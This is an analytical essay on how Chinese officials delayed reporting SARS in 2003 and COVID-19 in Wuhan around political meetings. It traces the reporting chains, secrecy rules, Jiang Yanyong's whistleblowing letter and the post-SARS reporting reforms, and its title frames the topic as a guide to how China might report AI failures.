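# Delayed disclosure of SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in Wuhan around political meetings, and what it suggests about reporting AI failures in China

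## How bad news moves through the Chinese state

Chinese officials held back news of a new disease in 2003 and again in January 2020, both times while legislatures or party bodies were meeting. It is unclear whether the meetings caused the delays or only coincided with them. The answer could help predict how a Chinese company, state laboratory or national project would report a dangerous failure of an advanced AI system.

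Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a form of pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. It infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349. COVID-19 was detected in December 2019 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province and a city of more than 11 million. Doctors raised the alarm within weeks in both outbreaks. A set of offices whose duties and loyalties are hard to guess from their names determined what happened to those warnings.

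### Three kinds of reporting

Upward reporting means informing higher authorities, but not the public, of what a hospital, company or local office knows. Public disclosure means informing the population through bulletins, press conferences or the media. International notification means informing the World Health Organization (WHO) or another state. Different people decide on each, and one can stall while the others go ahead.

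In 2003, reports of SARS reached Beijing while the public still knew nothing, and officials restricted information again after disclosing the outbreak. Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist, finds in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) that the national health ministry learned of the disease in January and informed WHO and the provincial health bureaus around 7 February. Guangdong officials told the public at press conferences on 11 February. But the provincial propaganda bureau stopped press coverage on 23 February, and the authorities shared little with WHO until early April.

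*Politics of China's Crisis Management Against COVID-19* (Chen 2020) dates the Chinese government's report of COVID-19 to WHO to 31 December 2019, less than a month after doctors detected the virus and much sooner than in the case of SARS. But officials did not confirm that the virus passed between people until 20 January, so the early report lacked the information most likely to prompt action.

Reporting bad news to superiors may also count against an official at his next appraisal, while releasing it to the public may start a panic. In 2003, a doctor or journalist who released such news without the ministry's permission could be prosecuted under secrecy rules.

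### From the hospital to the party leadership

A doctor who sees an unusual pneumonia tells the hospital's public health department. The hospital tells the local branch of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the technical body that investigates outbreaks. The local CDC tells the local health authority, which briefs the city or provincial government and, separately, the national health ministry (the Ministry of Health in 2003, the National Health Commission in 2020). The ministry reports to the State Council, China's cabinet, and from there the news reaches Communist Party leaders. Since 2004, an online direct reporting system has allowed hospitals to bypass the middle of this chain, though the offices in the chain kept their powers.

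Officials have more discretion in the last steps of reporting than in the first. Swaine's *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, a study of the COVID-19 response, describes what usually happens after a local report reaches Beijing. The central authorities send an investigation team to check the report and guide the local response. A senior official responsible for the field then decides whether to tell the top leadership. If told, the leaders usually agree on how serious the matter is before they act, and they put one person in charge, typically the head of a "leading small group", a party body that coordinates ministries. The leaders may also hear of a crisis from the media or their own informal contacts, which gives them some check on what officials report.

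The national CDC is one of the weaker bodies in this system, although it looks like the natural centre. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) explains that it gives technical advice but has no administrative authority over hospitals or even its own local branches. According to Swaine, Zhong Nanshan, the physician who became famous during SARS, complained after the Wuhan outbreak that the CDC's rank was too low, and that it had to report level by level and could not address the public directly.

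### Why a health office answers first to its mayor

Every local health office answers to both the health authority one level above it and the government of its own city or province. Chinese officials call the first line of authority *tiao*, a strip running down from the centre, and the second *kuai*, a block of territory.

Local leaders' orders carry more weight than instructions from the professional line. Lv and colleagues describe the professional line's instructions as non-binding, whereas local leaders issue binding orders, and an official's career depends on how he carries those out. According to Huang, territorial governments in 2003 also set the size, staffing and budget of their health bureaus, and the health ministry's policy documents served mainly as guidance that took effect only if the territorial government went along. The health minister was an ordinary member of the party's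 Central Committee and had no seat in the Politburo, the party's inner leadership. A health bureau whose minister and governor wanted different things therefore had good reason to follow the governor.

The party secretary of a city or province ranks above its mayor or governor and, as Chen notes, generally has the final say in local affairs. The dismissals after each outbreak reflect a shift in whom the central leadership held responsible. In 2003 it removed the mayor of Beijing and the health minister, whereas in February 2020 it began by removing the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan.

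Political scientists call this arrangement fragmented authoritarianism, a term that goes back to work by David Lampton and Kenneth Lieberthal in the 1980s and early 1990s. In this account, authority below the very top of the Chinese state is split among ministries and territories, so policy emerges from long bargaining. The divisions run between parallel organizations as well as between levels of government. In 2003, for example, 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals belonged to the army and were outside the health ministry's control. When the parties cannot agree, only a higher authority can break the deadlock. Officials who know this tend to push awkward decisions upward to escape blame. Top leaders then receive more items than they can attend to, and a new disease in one province has to compete with the rest.

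Huang cautions that the model is static and explains less about how the core of the state changes than about how it works. But the arrangement it describes has lasted. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, Yang (2026) reviews the reforms that followed COVID-19, including two major laws of 2025, and concludes that they strengthened the vertical lines but did not abolish territorial authority or remove the incentive to contain bad news politically first.

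### What promotion rewards

Divided authority does more harm because local leaders mostly do not gain by speaking up. Superiors judge them through the cadre evaluation system, a set of annual targets with different weights. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) reports that researchers agree this system best explains how local officials behave, including when they disregard central policy. Officials favor targets that superiors can measure, such as economic growth, over those they cannot. Lv and colleagues rank social stability as the most important target, because a street protest, particularly during an important political event, can end a leader's career. Leaders get comparatively little credit for handling an outbreak well, and news of one threatens both stability and growth because it frightens the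 public and keeps tourists and shoppers at home.

Officials also fear looking worse than their rivals. Huang argues that officials at all levels distort what they report upward because any mishap in their territory may be used as an excuse to pass them over for promotion. He grants that this happens everywhere, but says that citizens' groups in democracies help check what officials do, while superiors in China depend much more on their subordinates' own accounts.

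The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the system motivates lower officials unevenly, since many of them will never be promoted out of their home province. The promotion argument therefore fits a mayor or governor better than a hospital administrator, who may keep quiet because his boss told him to. Officials also risk dismissal for concealment, as the dismissals of 2003 and 2020 showed. An official who hides an outbreak is gambling that it will fade before anyone above him notices, which can seem reasonable in the first days, when there are only a handful of cases.

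### The political calendar

The bet is more tempting in some weeks of the year. The longest political cycle follows the Communist Party's national congress, which meets every five years and leads to a new party leadership. The government changes hands at the legislature's session the following March. After the November 2002 congress, the old ministers stayed in office for about four months while their successors waited, and the first known SARS case dates from the start of that period. January 2020 fell between congresses, with no handover in progress.

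The "two sessions" are the annual parallel meetings of a people's congress and a political consultative conference. At the national level, these are the National People's Congress (NPC), which is the legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. According to Beijing Review's *What are the Two Sessions?*, the national meetings usually last around ten days in March. About 3,000 NPC deputies travel to Beijing to hear the premier's government work report, approve the budget and the plan for economic and social development, and receive reports from the highest court and the chief prosecutor.

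As of 2019, the NPC had never voted down a proposed law, according to Caixin Global's *Six Things to Know About China's 'Two Sessions'*, although only two-thirds of deputies backed the Three Gorges Dam in 1992. Foreign reporters often call the annual session ceremonial for this reason. Snape, Wang and Li dispute that view in *What Can China's "Two Sessions" Tell Us about Its Covid-19 "Normalization" Policy?*. Officials spend three to six months drafting the work report, with comments from provinces and ministries, and the whole bureaucracy takes its priorities for the year from it. From the mid-1980s the NPC met every March until COVID-19 delayed the 2020 session to May.

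Cities and provinces hold their own two sessions before the national ones, usually in January. China Daily's *Two sessions a window into understanding China's democracy* (2022) describes five levels of people's congress, from township to nation. Residents directly elect the township and county deputies, and each congress from county to province elects the deputies to the one above it. At a local session, leaders present their annual work report, and the congress approves policies and passes local legislation. In a year of turnover, new leaders also take office. Guangdong's new provincial government took office on 20 January 2003, while health experts were already investigating the strange pneumonia.

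Officials want quiet during all these meetings, partly because the meetings are public displays. The National People's Congress (2026) describes press conferences, briefings and staged encounters with ministers that publicise the session and "showcase the conduct of deputies". A governor presenting a year of achievements does not want questions about a cluster of pneumonia cases.

The other reason is security. A major political date gives people with a grievance an obvious time to gather, so the state acts beforehand to prevent it. *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, a statistical study of detentions in China from 1998 to 2014, attributes more than 20 percent of dissident detentions to such focal events alone. Radio Free Asia's *China's stability maintenance system kicks into high gear on 'sensitive dates'* describes state security police posting a guard outside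 a Beijing journalist's home in late February, and dissidents told the broadcaster that similar measures precede each party congress. Freedom House (2026) reports that on 12 February, weeks before the two sessions, the internet regulator ordered platforms to remove or demote content that "incites negative feelings". This evidence does not directly concern disease reports, but it does establish that the state tightens control over information and people at predictable times, which a health official would know as well as anyone.

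A meeting can also slow a response without anyone intending to hide anything, because leaders preparing for a congress have less time to read reports. Huang thinks this probably happened among top leaders in early 2003, when no explicit directive on SARS came until 2 April. The Lunar New Year holiday also falls in January or February, close to the local sessions. Offices empty and local economies depend on travellers just when politicians want calm, so official silence in January could have several causes.

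### Concealment, delay and uncertainty

Deliberate concealment means that an official knows something, has a way to report it, and holds it back, alters it or orders others to keep silent. Bureaucratic delay means that officials wait for a signature, a panel of experts or an office with the power to act, and it can happen without any intent to conceal. Honest scientific uncertainty means that the people who should report do not yet understand what they are seeing.

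A report from Guangdong illustrates both bureaucratic delay and limited knowledge. Health experts finished it in late January 2003 and marked it top secret, and Huang writes that for three days no provincial official with clearance was available to open it. This delay was bureaucratic, though it resulted from a choice to classify the report. The report also failed to mention that the disease showed signs of being highly contagious, and the experts' limited knowledge is a fair explanation for that omission. By contrast, Huang writes that Beijing authorities deliberately concealed the scale of the epidemic from the party's own leaders that March for fear of disturbing the NPC.

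Other acts are harder to classify. In January 2020 the Wuhan health authority confirmed a case only if the patient had a link to a particular seafood market. Lv and colleagues treat the rule as part of an effort by local governments to hide the outbreak and then play it down. Swaine allows for a more innocent explanation, that the confusion of 2003 had taught officials to wait for clear criteria and expert consensus before reporting anything. He finds no clear proof in open sources that officials deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. But that is a demanding standard, because an official can suppress reports of a disease without knowing how bad it will become.

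*China's Early COVID-19 Struggles Have an All-Too-Mundane Explanation* (The Diplomat, 2020) emphasizes relations between levels of government, whose actions and inaction delayed a coordinated response for nearly a month. Peaple (2024), in *How Covid Wasn't Contained*, introduces Yang's book on Wuhan as an account of how failed reporting, groupthink among experts and weaknesses in the political system combined. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open how much each factor contributed. That matters for choosing remedies, because penalties for lying don't correct experts' sincere mistakes and better laboratories don't make a governor willing to hear bad news.

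The most useful test of whether officials were concealing an outbreak or were uncertain about it is to compare what the same office told different audiences. If a health authority briefs its mayor on new cases and tells the public on the same day that there are none, uncertainty cannot account for the difference. If it gives everyone the same hesitant and mistaken account, uncertainty is a plausible explanation. A political meeting can give officials a motive to conceal cases and can keep leaders too busy to make decisions, but it does not make the virus itself harder to identify. It might deepen scientific uncertainty only by affecting the judgment of experts, which Yang argues the political system can distort as alarming information moves upward.

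## SARS, November 2002 to April 2003

Provincial leaders in Guangdong controlled the news about SARS until late February 2003, while the disease stayed mostly in their province. In March it reached Beijing, where the NPC was about to meet, and control passed to officials there. The city government, the health ministry and the army each knew about some of the patients. By then officials had much better reason to know that the disease was dangerous, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for the silence in Beijing than for the earlier silence in Guangdong.

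### The first cases in Guangdong

The earliest known patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, a city southwest of the provincial capital, Guangzhou. More cases appeared in Heyuan and Zhongshan, and by mid-December local health workers had noticed an unfamiliar pneumonia. Experts visited Heyuan on 2 January 2003 and concluded that a virus was the cause. A doctor in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan also reported the disease to the local anti-epidemic station, a forerunner of the local CDC.

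In his chapter for the Institute of Medicine, Huang believes that the station told the provincial health bureau, which then told the provincial government and the ministry. He infers this from the dates, since the ministry's experts arrived in Guangzhou on 20 January and the new provincial government ordered an investigation at almost the same time. If he is right, upward reporting took less than three weeks, which is reasonably fast for a disease that had not yet been named.

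By early January, people in Heyuan were buying up antibiotics. Newspapers in Guangdong covered the panic but gave most of their space to official denials. *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in China, cites a 9 January headline that dismissed the unknown virus in Heyuan as a rumor. Experts had diagnosed a viral infection there a week earlier, though the officials behind the denial may not have known. The public received no correction until February.

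Hong Kong's newspapers were freer than those on the mainland and carried more than ten reports about the outbreak in January. Senior health officials in Hong Kong overlooked them until 10 February, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's inquiry, *Gathering of information/intelligence about epidemic of infectious diseases in the Mainland*. Inattention can evidently delay a response even where nobody censors the news.

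### The report of late January

Experts from the ministry and the province next investigated the cases in Zhongshan and wrote a report. In Huang's account, they sent it to the provincial health bureau on 27 January. This was the top-secret report that lay unopened for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals across the province, but most staff were on holiday for the Lunar New Year and few noticed it. The story of the unopened report comes from John Pomfret's article in the *Washington Post* of 3 April 2003. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* quotes the passage and attributes it to Pomfret's medical informants, whom it does not name.

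Other sources give a different date and different contents. The Hong Kong Legislative Council found that the Guangdong health bureau issued a notice on 23 January, attaching an investigation report with detailed information on infection control. A chronology in a Chinese science journal, *关于SARS的发展与学术动态* (2003), also dates the notice to 23 January and states that it went to the whole province. According to the chronology, the notice gave the first description of the symptoms, diagnosis and treatment, along with advice on ventilation and on preventing infection in hospitals. In a later recollection by staff of TIME magazine, senior party officials in the province received a secret document which warned that the disease was highly infectious and recommended isolating patients and giving staff masks, goggles and gloves.

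This conflicts with Huang's statement that the top-secret report omitted signs of contagion and did not call for rigorous precautions. There may have been two documents, or Pomfret's informants may have misremembered one. The Hong Kong legislators' account of the contents is probably more reliable, because the Chinese chronology gives the same date and also mentions advice on preventing infection in hospitals. If so, Guangdong's specialists knew enough by 23 January to protect hospital staff, and the three-day delay would matter less than the restrictions on who could read the advice.

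Those restrictions did harm outside Guangdong. Because the report was secret, Guangdong's health authorities could not discuss it with their counterparts in other provinces. Doctors in Beijing had little information when their first patient arrived in March. In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, a patient saw doctors around 20 March but was not correctly diagnosed until early April. The Hong Kong authorities did not know that the report existed. *SARS in Hong Kong*, a review that the territory's government commissioned from the SARS Expert Committee, concludes that accurate information from Guangdong might have made Hong Kong's epidemic less severe.

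### A secret that nobody had to report

Two bodies of law governed news of a new disease, and they worked badly together. The first concerned state secrets. On 23 January 1996 the health ministry and the State Secrets Bureau jointly issued a rule that classified the most serious infectious diseases as "highly secret" from the first case until they were officially announced. ChinaFile gives that date and wording, although the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges* noted in 2004 that the text did not appear to be available. Huang describes the secrecy regulations more broadly, as making any infectious disease secret until the ministry, or an organ it had authorized, announced it.

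The second was the Law on Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases of 1989. Article 23 required provincial governments to publicize epidemics promptly and accurately, but only after the ministry had authorized them. The law also listed the diseases that officials had to report, and atypical pneumonia, as doctors then called SARS, was not on the list. The law allowed additions but set no procedure for making them, and the ministry did not add SARS until mid-April.

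A doctor who told a newspaper about the new pneumonia in January therefore risked prosecution, while a local official who failed to report it upward broke no reporting rule. Joseph Fewsmith points out in *China's Response to SARS* that the law did forbid concealing outbreaks that threatened public health. But that ban did nothing to help in 2003, because it is hard to enforce when another rule makes the same information secret.

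Similar limits applied to Guangdong's dealings with Hong Kong. The ministry had authorized the province to exchange information directly on only four diseases: cholera, malaria, viral hepatitis and HIV/AIDS. A Hong Kong health official telephoned Guangdong on 10 February to ask about the pneumonia but could not reach anyone. She then faxed a letter asking for the number of patients, their symptoms and the cause, but got no answer to the letter or her later calls. Hong Kong's director of health, Margaret Chan, eventually reached an official at the ministry in Beijing, who promised to look into it.

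The secrecy rules explain why doctors, journalists and perhaps provincial health officials stayed silent, but not why the ministry did, since it could have ended the secrecy at any time by making an announcement. The rules also didn't stop Guangdong from holding press conferences once rumors had made silence pointless.

### Rumors, a press conference and a second blackout

The provincial party secretary, Zhang Dejiang, shut down media coverage on the eve of the Lunar New Year, according to a later TIME account. He reportedly feared that panic would reduce the heavy holiday spending on food and travel. TIME attributes his remark to his deputy about this to a source who asked for anonymity, so the motive is less certain than the blackout. Huang also finds evidence that the provincial government considered the local economy when deciding whether to publicize the outbreak.

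The blackout failed because people spread word of the disease by mobile phone. On 8 February, text messages about a "deadly flu" began circulating in Guangzhou, and by that evening people were discussing bird flu and anthrax on local websites. Two days later, the local media carried a circular that acknowledged the disease and advised people to ventilate rooms, wash their hands and use vinegar fumes. Residents of Guangzhou and other cities then emptied the pharmacies of antibiotics and flu medicine, and some places ran out of vinegar.

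At press conferences on 11 February, provincial health officials reported 305 cases, including five deaths. They admitted that they had no effective drug and had only tentatively contained the outbreak. But the Guangzhou city government declared the disease "comprehensively" under control the same day, and on 12 February Xinhua, the state news agency, announced that the pneumonia was under control and that there were no new cases. The panic subsided and people stopped taking precautions.

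Newspapers could report on the disease for a short time. Some began to question how the government had handled it, and on 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage. Huang presents the press criticism as the trigger for this second blackout, which began ten days before the NPC opened and continued through the run-up to it.

By then the virus had left the province. A professor from Guangzhou stayed at a Hong Kong hotel on 21 and 22 February and infected other people there, including a visitor who later started a large outbreak at the city's Prince of Wales Hospital. Three travelers from Singapore stayed at the same hotel and were hospitalized with pneumonia after returning home.

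### How much the doctors knew

Huang warns against blaming everything on secrecy. Doctors had little idea what caused the disease or how and how quickly it spread, and countries with open governments, such as Canada, also struggled to control it. He calls SARS a natural disaster in this sense, but he has no doubt that official inaction turned the first outbreak into a crisis.

Gail Henderson, a medical sociologist, testified at *Dangerous Secrets* (2003), a roundtable held by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, and criticized its title. She argued that few governments of any kind had been immediately open about the spread of HIV, and that critics were using public health as shorthand for a political judgment on China. She also stressed that experts in May 2003 still had trouble deciding what counted as a SARS case.

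The cause was hard to find. Many investigators in Hong Kong and abroad wrongly suspected bird flu. At a briefing on 11 February, Zhong Nanshan said that doctors had not yet found the cause but that it might be a virus. On 18 February the Chinese CDC's chief virologist announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium, after looking at just two samples.

But the political system was responsible for some of the ignorance. Only the Chinese CDC could legally hold samples of the virus, so researchers from other government organizations repeatedly traveled to Guangdong and returned without any. Even the CDC had to negotiate for samples with local disease-control centers. The army's medical academy examined a sample from Guangzhou on 26 February and saw virus particles that virologists identified as a coronavirus, according to the chronology *关于SARS的发展与学术动态*. Health authorities did not certify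 the finding until 9 April, after the University of Hong Kong had announced the same discovery on 22 March.

Even without knowing the cause, doctors could also see that the disease was spreading to hospital staff. At the press conference of 11 February, officials said that nearly a third of the patients in Guangdong were health workers. By the end of the month, health workers made up almost half of Guangzhou's 900 cases, according to figures Huang takes from Pomfret. Huang suggests that the failure to call for strict precautions in January may explain the high share. Uncertainty about the cause is a reasonable excuse for poor protection in January, but a weak one for telling the public in mid-February that the danger had passed, and an even weaker one for stopping the press from asking about the outbreak.

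### Beijing during the NPC

The first SARS patient in northern China entered the army's No. 301 Hospital in Beijing on 2 March, three days before the NPC opened. (Huang also writes that the epidemic was "raging" in Beijing by 1 March, which is hard to reconcile with the more specific admission date.) At the session, Hu Jintao became president and Wen Jiabao became premier, completing the first orderly transfer of leadership in more than fifty years of Communist rule.

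Officials told the Chinese media not to report on the disease during the two-week session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fearing Panic, China Remains Quiet About Mystery Illness*. Doctors received a similar instruction, and the main source for this is Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon who once headed the surgery department at No. 301. TIME (2003) published a translation of his signed statement, in which he described what colleagues had told him.

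Around the time of the two sessions, Jiang wrote, No. 301 admitted a very sick old man and transferred him to No. 302, an infectious disease hospital, because doctors suspected SARS. The staff at No. 302 had no experience with the disease, and ten doctors and nurses caught it while treating him. The man died two days after he was admitted, and his wife died soon after. Health ministry officials only then called a meeting of hospital leaders and told them that Beijing had cases. The officials forbade them to publicize this, in order to "ensure stability" as the two sessions began.

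Jiang's account of the meeting is secondhand. *TIME* found another physician in the Beijing area who confirmed that medical staff had been warned about SARS and told to keep quiet, but two doctors, one of them anonymous, cannot establish exactly what ministry officials said. The instruction to the media makes their story more believable because it applied the same policy to another group in the same weeks. If the account is accurate, officials themselves gave the NPC as their reason for silence, so the evidence for their motive goes beyond the dates.

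Some NPC delegates were worried enough by what they had heard to petition the government for a disaster response system that would deliver reliable information efficiently. But just after the session, staff at two major Beijing hospitals told the *Los Angeles Times* that they had not heard of WHO's global warning and had not been told to take extra precautions.

### Who hid the numbers from whom

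According to Huang, the city government withheld the scale of the outbreak from both the public and the party's central leadership until April. It apparently believed it could manage alone and refused the ministry's help, and the ministry had few ways to make it disclose the numbers.

The central leadership did have some information, however. The health ministry had known about the Guangdong outbreak since January, and Huang thinks it safe to assume that the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told the vice premier responsible for health. If Jiang's account of the hospital meeting is correct, ministry officials also knew in March that Beijing had cases, but the top leaders may not have known how many.

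Another reason for caution about the claim that subordinates deceived the party leadership is that it suited the leadership. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China observed that Chinese newspapers could later criticize local officials over SARS and present the central government as the people's rescuer, but could not discuss central censorship's role. The city's deception was probably real, since Huang and Fewsmith both describe it. But a fully informed leadership might still not have told the public during the NPC.

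### Patients in army hospitals

Beijing's 16 army hospitals admitted many of the city's SARS patients. Civilian hospitals reported through the city's health authorities to the ministry, but army hospitals reported within the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose General Logistics Department ran its own response. The department designated No. 309 Hospital as its main hospital for SARS and, when that filled up, asked No. 302 to take more patients. Patients in army hospitals could therefore be missing from the ministry's total. Huang writes that the army hospitals withheld their figures from the ministry until mid-April.

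The civilian leaders had limited power over the army. Jiang Zemin, who had just handed over the party leadership and the presidency to Hu, remained chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. Wen spoke about the army's failure to report when he visited the Chinese CDC on 7 April, according to an account by Pomfret that Fewsmith repeats. In that account, Zhang Wenkang knew that the city and the army were concealing cases but could not control either. Fewsmith thinks the army began to release information only around 20 April, and may have held some back even then.

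Separate chains of command explain how the ministry's count could be too low, but not why the ministry insisted that the count was complete. If it lacked the army's figures, it could have said so. The Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials* reported that the ministry had claimed its figures included the 16 army hospitals. Philip Cunningham recalled in Nieman Reports that officials sometimes told the Beijing press corps that the total included army hospitals and sometimes that it did not.

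### WHO presses for access

The NPC closed on 18 March, but officials kept hiding the Beijing outbreak for another month. Immediately after the session, the foreign ministry said the outbreak in southern China was under control. Two days later, as unconfirmed reports of two deaths in Beijing spread, officials at the health ministry and the Chinese CDC said they had no information and no plans for a briefing.

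International pressure was building. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March after outbreaks in Hong Kong and Vietnam. On 15 March it named the disease SARS, called it a worldwide health threat and issued an emergency travel advisory. The Chinese media could not report the warning, but people passed it on by phone and email. The ministry had told WHO about the Guangdong outbreak in February, but according to WHO officials cited by the Congressional Research Service, the government began to supply information about it only after the March advisory. Even then, China declined to share biological samples, test results or details of treatment.

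Sources disagree about when the government first admitted that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong. Huang dates the admission to 25 March. According to Nieman Reports, the ministry announced the same day that it had not found "a single case of atypical pneumonia in Beijing" or anywhere else in China recently. The Congressional Research Service dates the first admission to 27 March, when officials raised the Guangdong total to more than 800 cases and acknowledged three deaths in Beijing. If the denial of 25 March and Jiang's account of the earlier meeting are both accurate, scientific uncertainty cannot explain the denial, because the ministry had already told hospital leaders the opposite in private.

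WHO had kept experts in Beijing since late February, and a further team arrived in late March at the ministry's invitation. The team waited at least eight days for permission to visit Guangdong. Permission came on 2 April, the same day WHO advised travelers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, its first such advice. Two days earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had called on other countries to suspend travel links with China. The Jamestown Foundation's *SARS Crisis* argues that the leadership responded to WHO only after the threat to foreign trade and investment had become clear in late March. The dates fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the leadership had just turned to other business after the NPC ended.

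Wen chaired a State Council meeting on SARS the same day. Based on a briefing by the health ministry, the meeting declared that SARS had "already been brought under effective control". It also set up a leading small group to direct prevention and report promptly to WHO. The leaders put Zhang Wenkang, the health minister, in charge of the group, which made him responsible for accurate reporting even though his ministry had just misinformed them. On 3 April, almost five months after the first known case, the Chinese CDC issued its first nationwide bulletin to hospitals on how to prevent the disease from spreading. Its director publicly apologized the next day for poor coordination.

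Access to hospitals in Beijing took longer. On 9 April, PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003) reported that the authorities had yet to approve WHO's requests to visit the city's hospitals. According to Huang, they finally let WHO into the army hospitals that same day. The *Washington Post* reported on 19 April that authorities acting on the city government's orders had moved more than 70 SARS patients out of hospitals before WHO's visits. According to ChinaFile, staff had patients driven around the city in taxis and buses until the inspectors left.

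### Jiang Yanyong's letter

Zhang Wenkang announced on television on 3 April that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS and three deaths. The Japan Times' *The man who tore down the cloak of silence* (2003) describes how Jiang, watching at home, could not believe the figures. He telephoned colleagues at No. 309 Hospital, who were as angry as he was. They later told him that their hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients and that seven of them had died.

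Jiang emailed two television stations and accused the minister of lying, but neither followed it up. He then gave a signed statement to Susan Jakes, a reporter for *TIME* in Beijing, and the magazine published it on its website on 8 April. He said that failing to disclose accurate statistics would "only lead to more deaths". When *TIME* called No. 309, a duty officer said that he "wasn't clear about this matter" and refused to give information.

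Jiang's signature mattered as much as his figures. People in China often challenged official claims anonymously, but Jiang put his full name and telephone number at the top of the page, as TIME (2003) noted when it named him its Asian newsmaker of the year. He was a party member, an army veteran and a surgeon at the hospital that treated China's top leaders, so officials could not easily dismiss him as a crank or a foreign agent. Other doctors then anonymously confirmed and added to his account. WHO raised his allegations with Chinese leaders.

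The ministry at first defended its figures. On 9 April a vice minister, Ma Xiaowei, announced 22 cases and four deaths in Beijing and said, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." A week later WHO's investigators said publicly that the international community did not trust the city's figures. One of them estimated that Beijing had between 100 and 200 cases, which was also too low.

| Date in 2003 | Official figures for Beijing | Competing figures |
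|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 cases, 3 deaths | None published that day |
| 8 April | 19 cases, 4 deaths | 60 patients and 7 deaths at one army hospital (Jiang, in TIME) |
| 9 April | 22 cases, 4 deaths | At least 120 cases at three army hospitals (Jiang, according to Fewsmith) |
| Mid-April | 37 cases, 4 deaths | 100 to 200 cases (a WHO expert, cited by the Congressional Research Service) |
| 20 April | 339 cases, 18 deaths, 402 more suspected cases | None published that day |

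### The correction of 20 April

Wen's language grew more urgent during April. On the 13th he told a national meeting that the situation remained grave, though he still described the epidemic as under effective control. Two days later, Gao Qiang, another vice minister of health, began leading an inspection team of several hundred people through Beijing's hospitals to register SARS patients directly, instead of relying on the offices that had been supplying the false count.

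On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, warned officials not to delay reports or cover up cases. Lower officials had largely ignored the State Council's meeting of 2 April but acted on this order. Huang attributes the difference to the party's ability to signal its priorities to the whole system. The content probably mattered too, since the State Council had told officials that SARS was under control, while the Standing Committee threatened to hold them responsible for hiding it.

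Gao announced the results at a televised press conference on 20 April. Beijing had 339 confirmed cases, nine times the 37 that officials had reported earlier in the week. He conceded that the ministry had prepared inadequately and given ineffective guidance, but denied that anyone had covered anything up. He said doctors had only recently confirmed many of the suspected cases, and the city's hospitals answered to different authorities that did not share statistics. Both points were partly true, but they do not explain why officials told doctors to keep quiet and moved patients out of sight of WHO.

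Zhang Wenkang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, had been due to speak at the press conference but did not appear. Less than an hour after Gao denied knowing of any dismissals, Xinhua announced that the party had removed both men from their party posts, which meant their government careers were over. Only two days earlier, Xinhua had named them deputy heads of a new SARS task force, which Fewsmith reads as a sign that nobody had yet decided to dismiss them.

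Their replacements had more authority. Wu Yi, a vice premier, took over the health ministry, and Wang Qishan, an experienced provincial leader and banker, became mayor. Fewsmith argues that the leadership chose them because they had the political weight to make uncooperative bureaucracies obey. By 8 May the authorities had dismissed or penalized more than 120 officials around the country for their handling of SARS, and by the end of the month, according to one estimate, they had disciplined nearly 1,000. A regulation on public health emergencies followed on 12 May.

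Huang found that case figures remained unreliable even after 17 April, tending to fall whenever senior leaders demanded a reduction. Police investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumors" by phone or internet. In April they arrested a man in Beijing for sending messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in the city. Two Xinhua editors lost their posts for publicizing a classified document on SARS, though Nieman Reports says the agency gave them other jobs. The leadership wanted subordinates to tell it the truth and was now willing to publish daily case counts, but it did not want citizens or journalists deciding what the public should know.

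### What happened to Jiang

Jiang told *TIME* soon after his letter appeared that he did not expect punishment, because he was a veteran party member doing his duty as a doctor. For almost a year he seemed to be right. In February 2004 he wrote a second letter, to the party leadership, condemning the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. He had been on duty at No. 301 on the night of 3 June that year, when scores of wounded people came into his emergency room. *TIME*'s *The Perils of Candor* recounts that Chinese authorities detained him on 1 June 2004, a few days before the fifteenth anniversary of the killings.

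The Tiananmen letter was the immediate cause of Jiang Yanyong's detention, but his SARS letter may have contributed. In an article excerpted in China Digital Times' *Who is behind Dr. Jiang’s detention?*, Jakes suggested that Jiang Yanyong had made an enemy of Jiang Zemin, who still headed the military commission, by bringing down two of his protégés, Zhang and Meng. That explanation fits Zhang, who had been Jiang Zemin's personal physician, better than Meng, whom Fewsmith describes as loyal to Hu Jintao. Jiang Yanyong died in March 2023 at 91, and Michigan Public (2023) marked his death by republishing part of Jakes's tribute from twenty years earlier.

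## The reporting system built after SARS

The central leadership responded to SARS mainly by making reports from hospitals reach Beijing faster and more directly. Between May 2003 and August 2004, it set deadlines of a few hours for reporting an unknown disease, threatened to punish officials who concealed one, and connected hospitals to the China CDC online. These changes addressed upward reporting, which had broken down in Beijing in March 2003, but did much less to improve public disclosure.

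### Deadlines and penalties

The State Council's *Regulation on Responses to Public Health Emergencies* (2011) is the amended version of an order dated 9 May 2003, during the SARS epidemic. It requires reports of any cluster of disease with an unknown cause, which covers cases like atypical pneumonia that the earlier rules had missed. It also requires reports of actual or possible outbreaks, lost samples of dangerous microbes, and serious food or workplace poisoning, and it sets a deadline for each office in the reporting chain.

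| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, CDC or other body that discovers the event | County health department | 2 hours |
| Health department | Government at its own level and, at the same time, the next health department up and the health ministry | 2 hours |
| County government | City government | 2 hours |
| City government | Provincial government | 2 hours |
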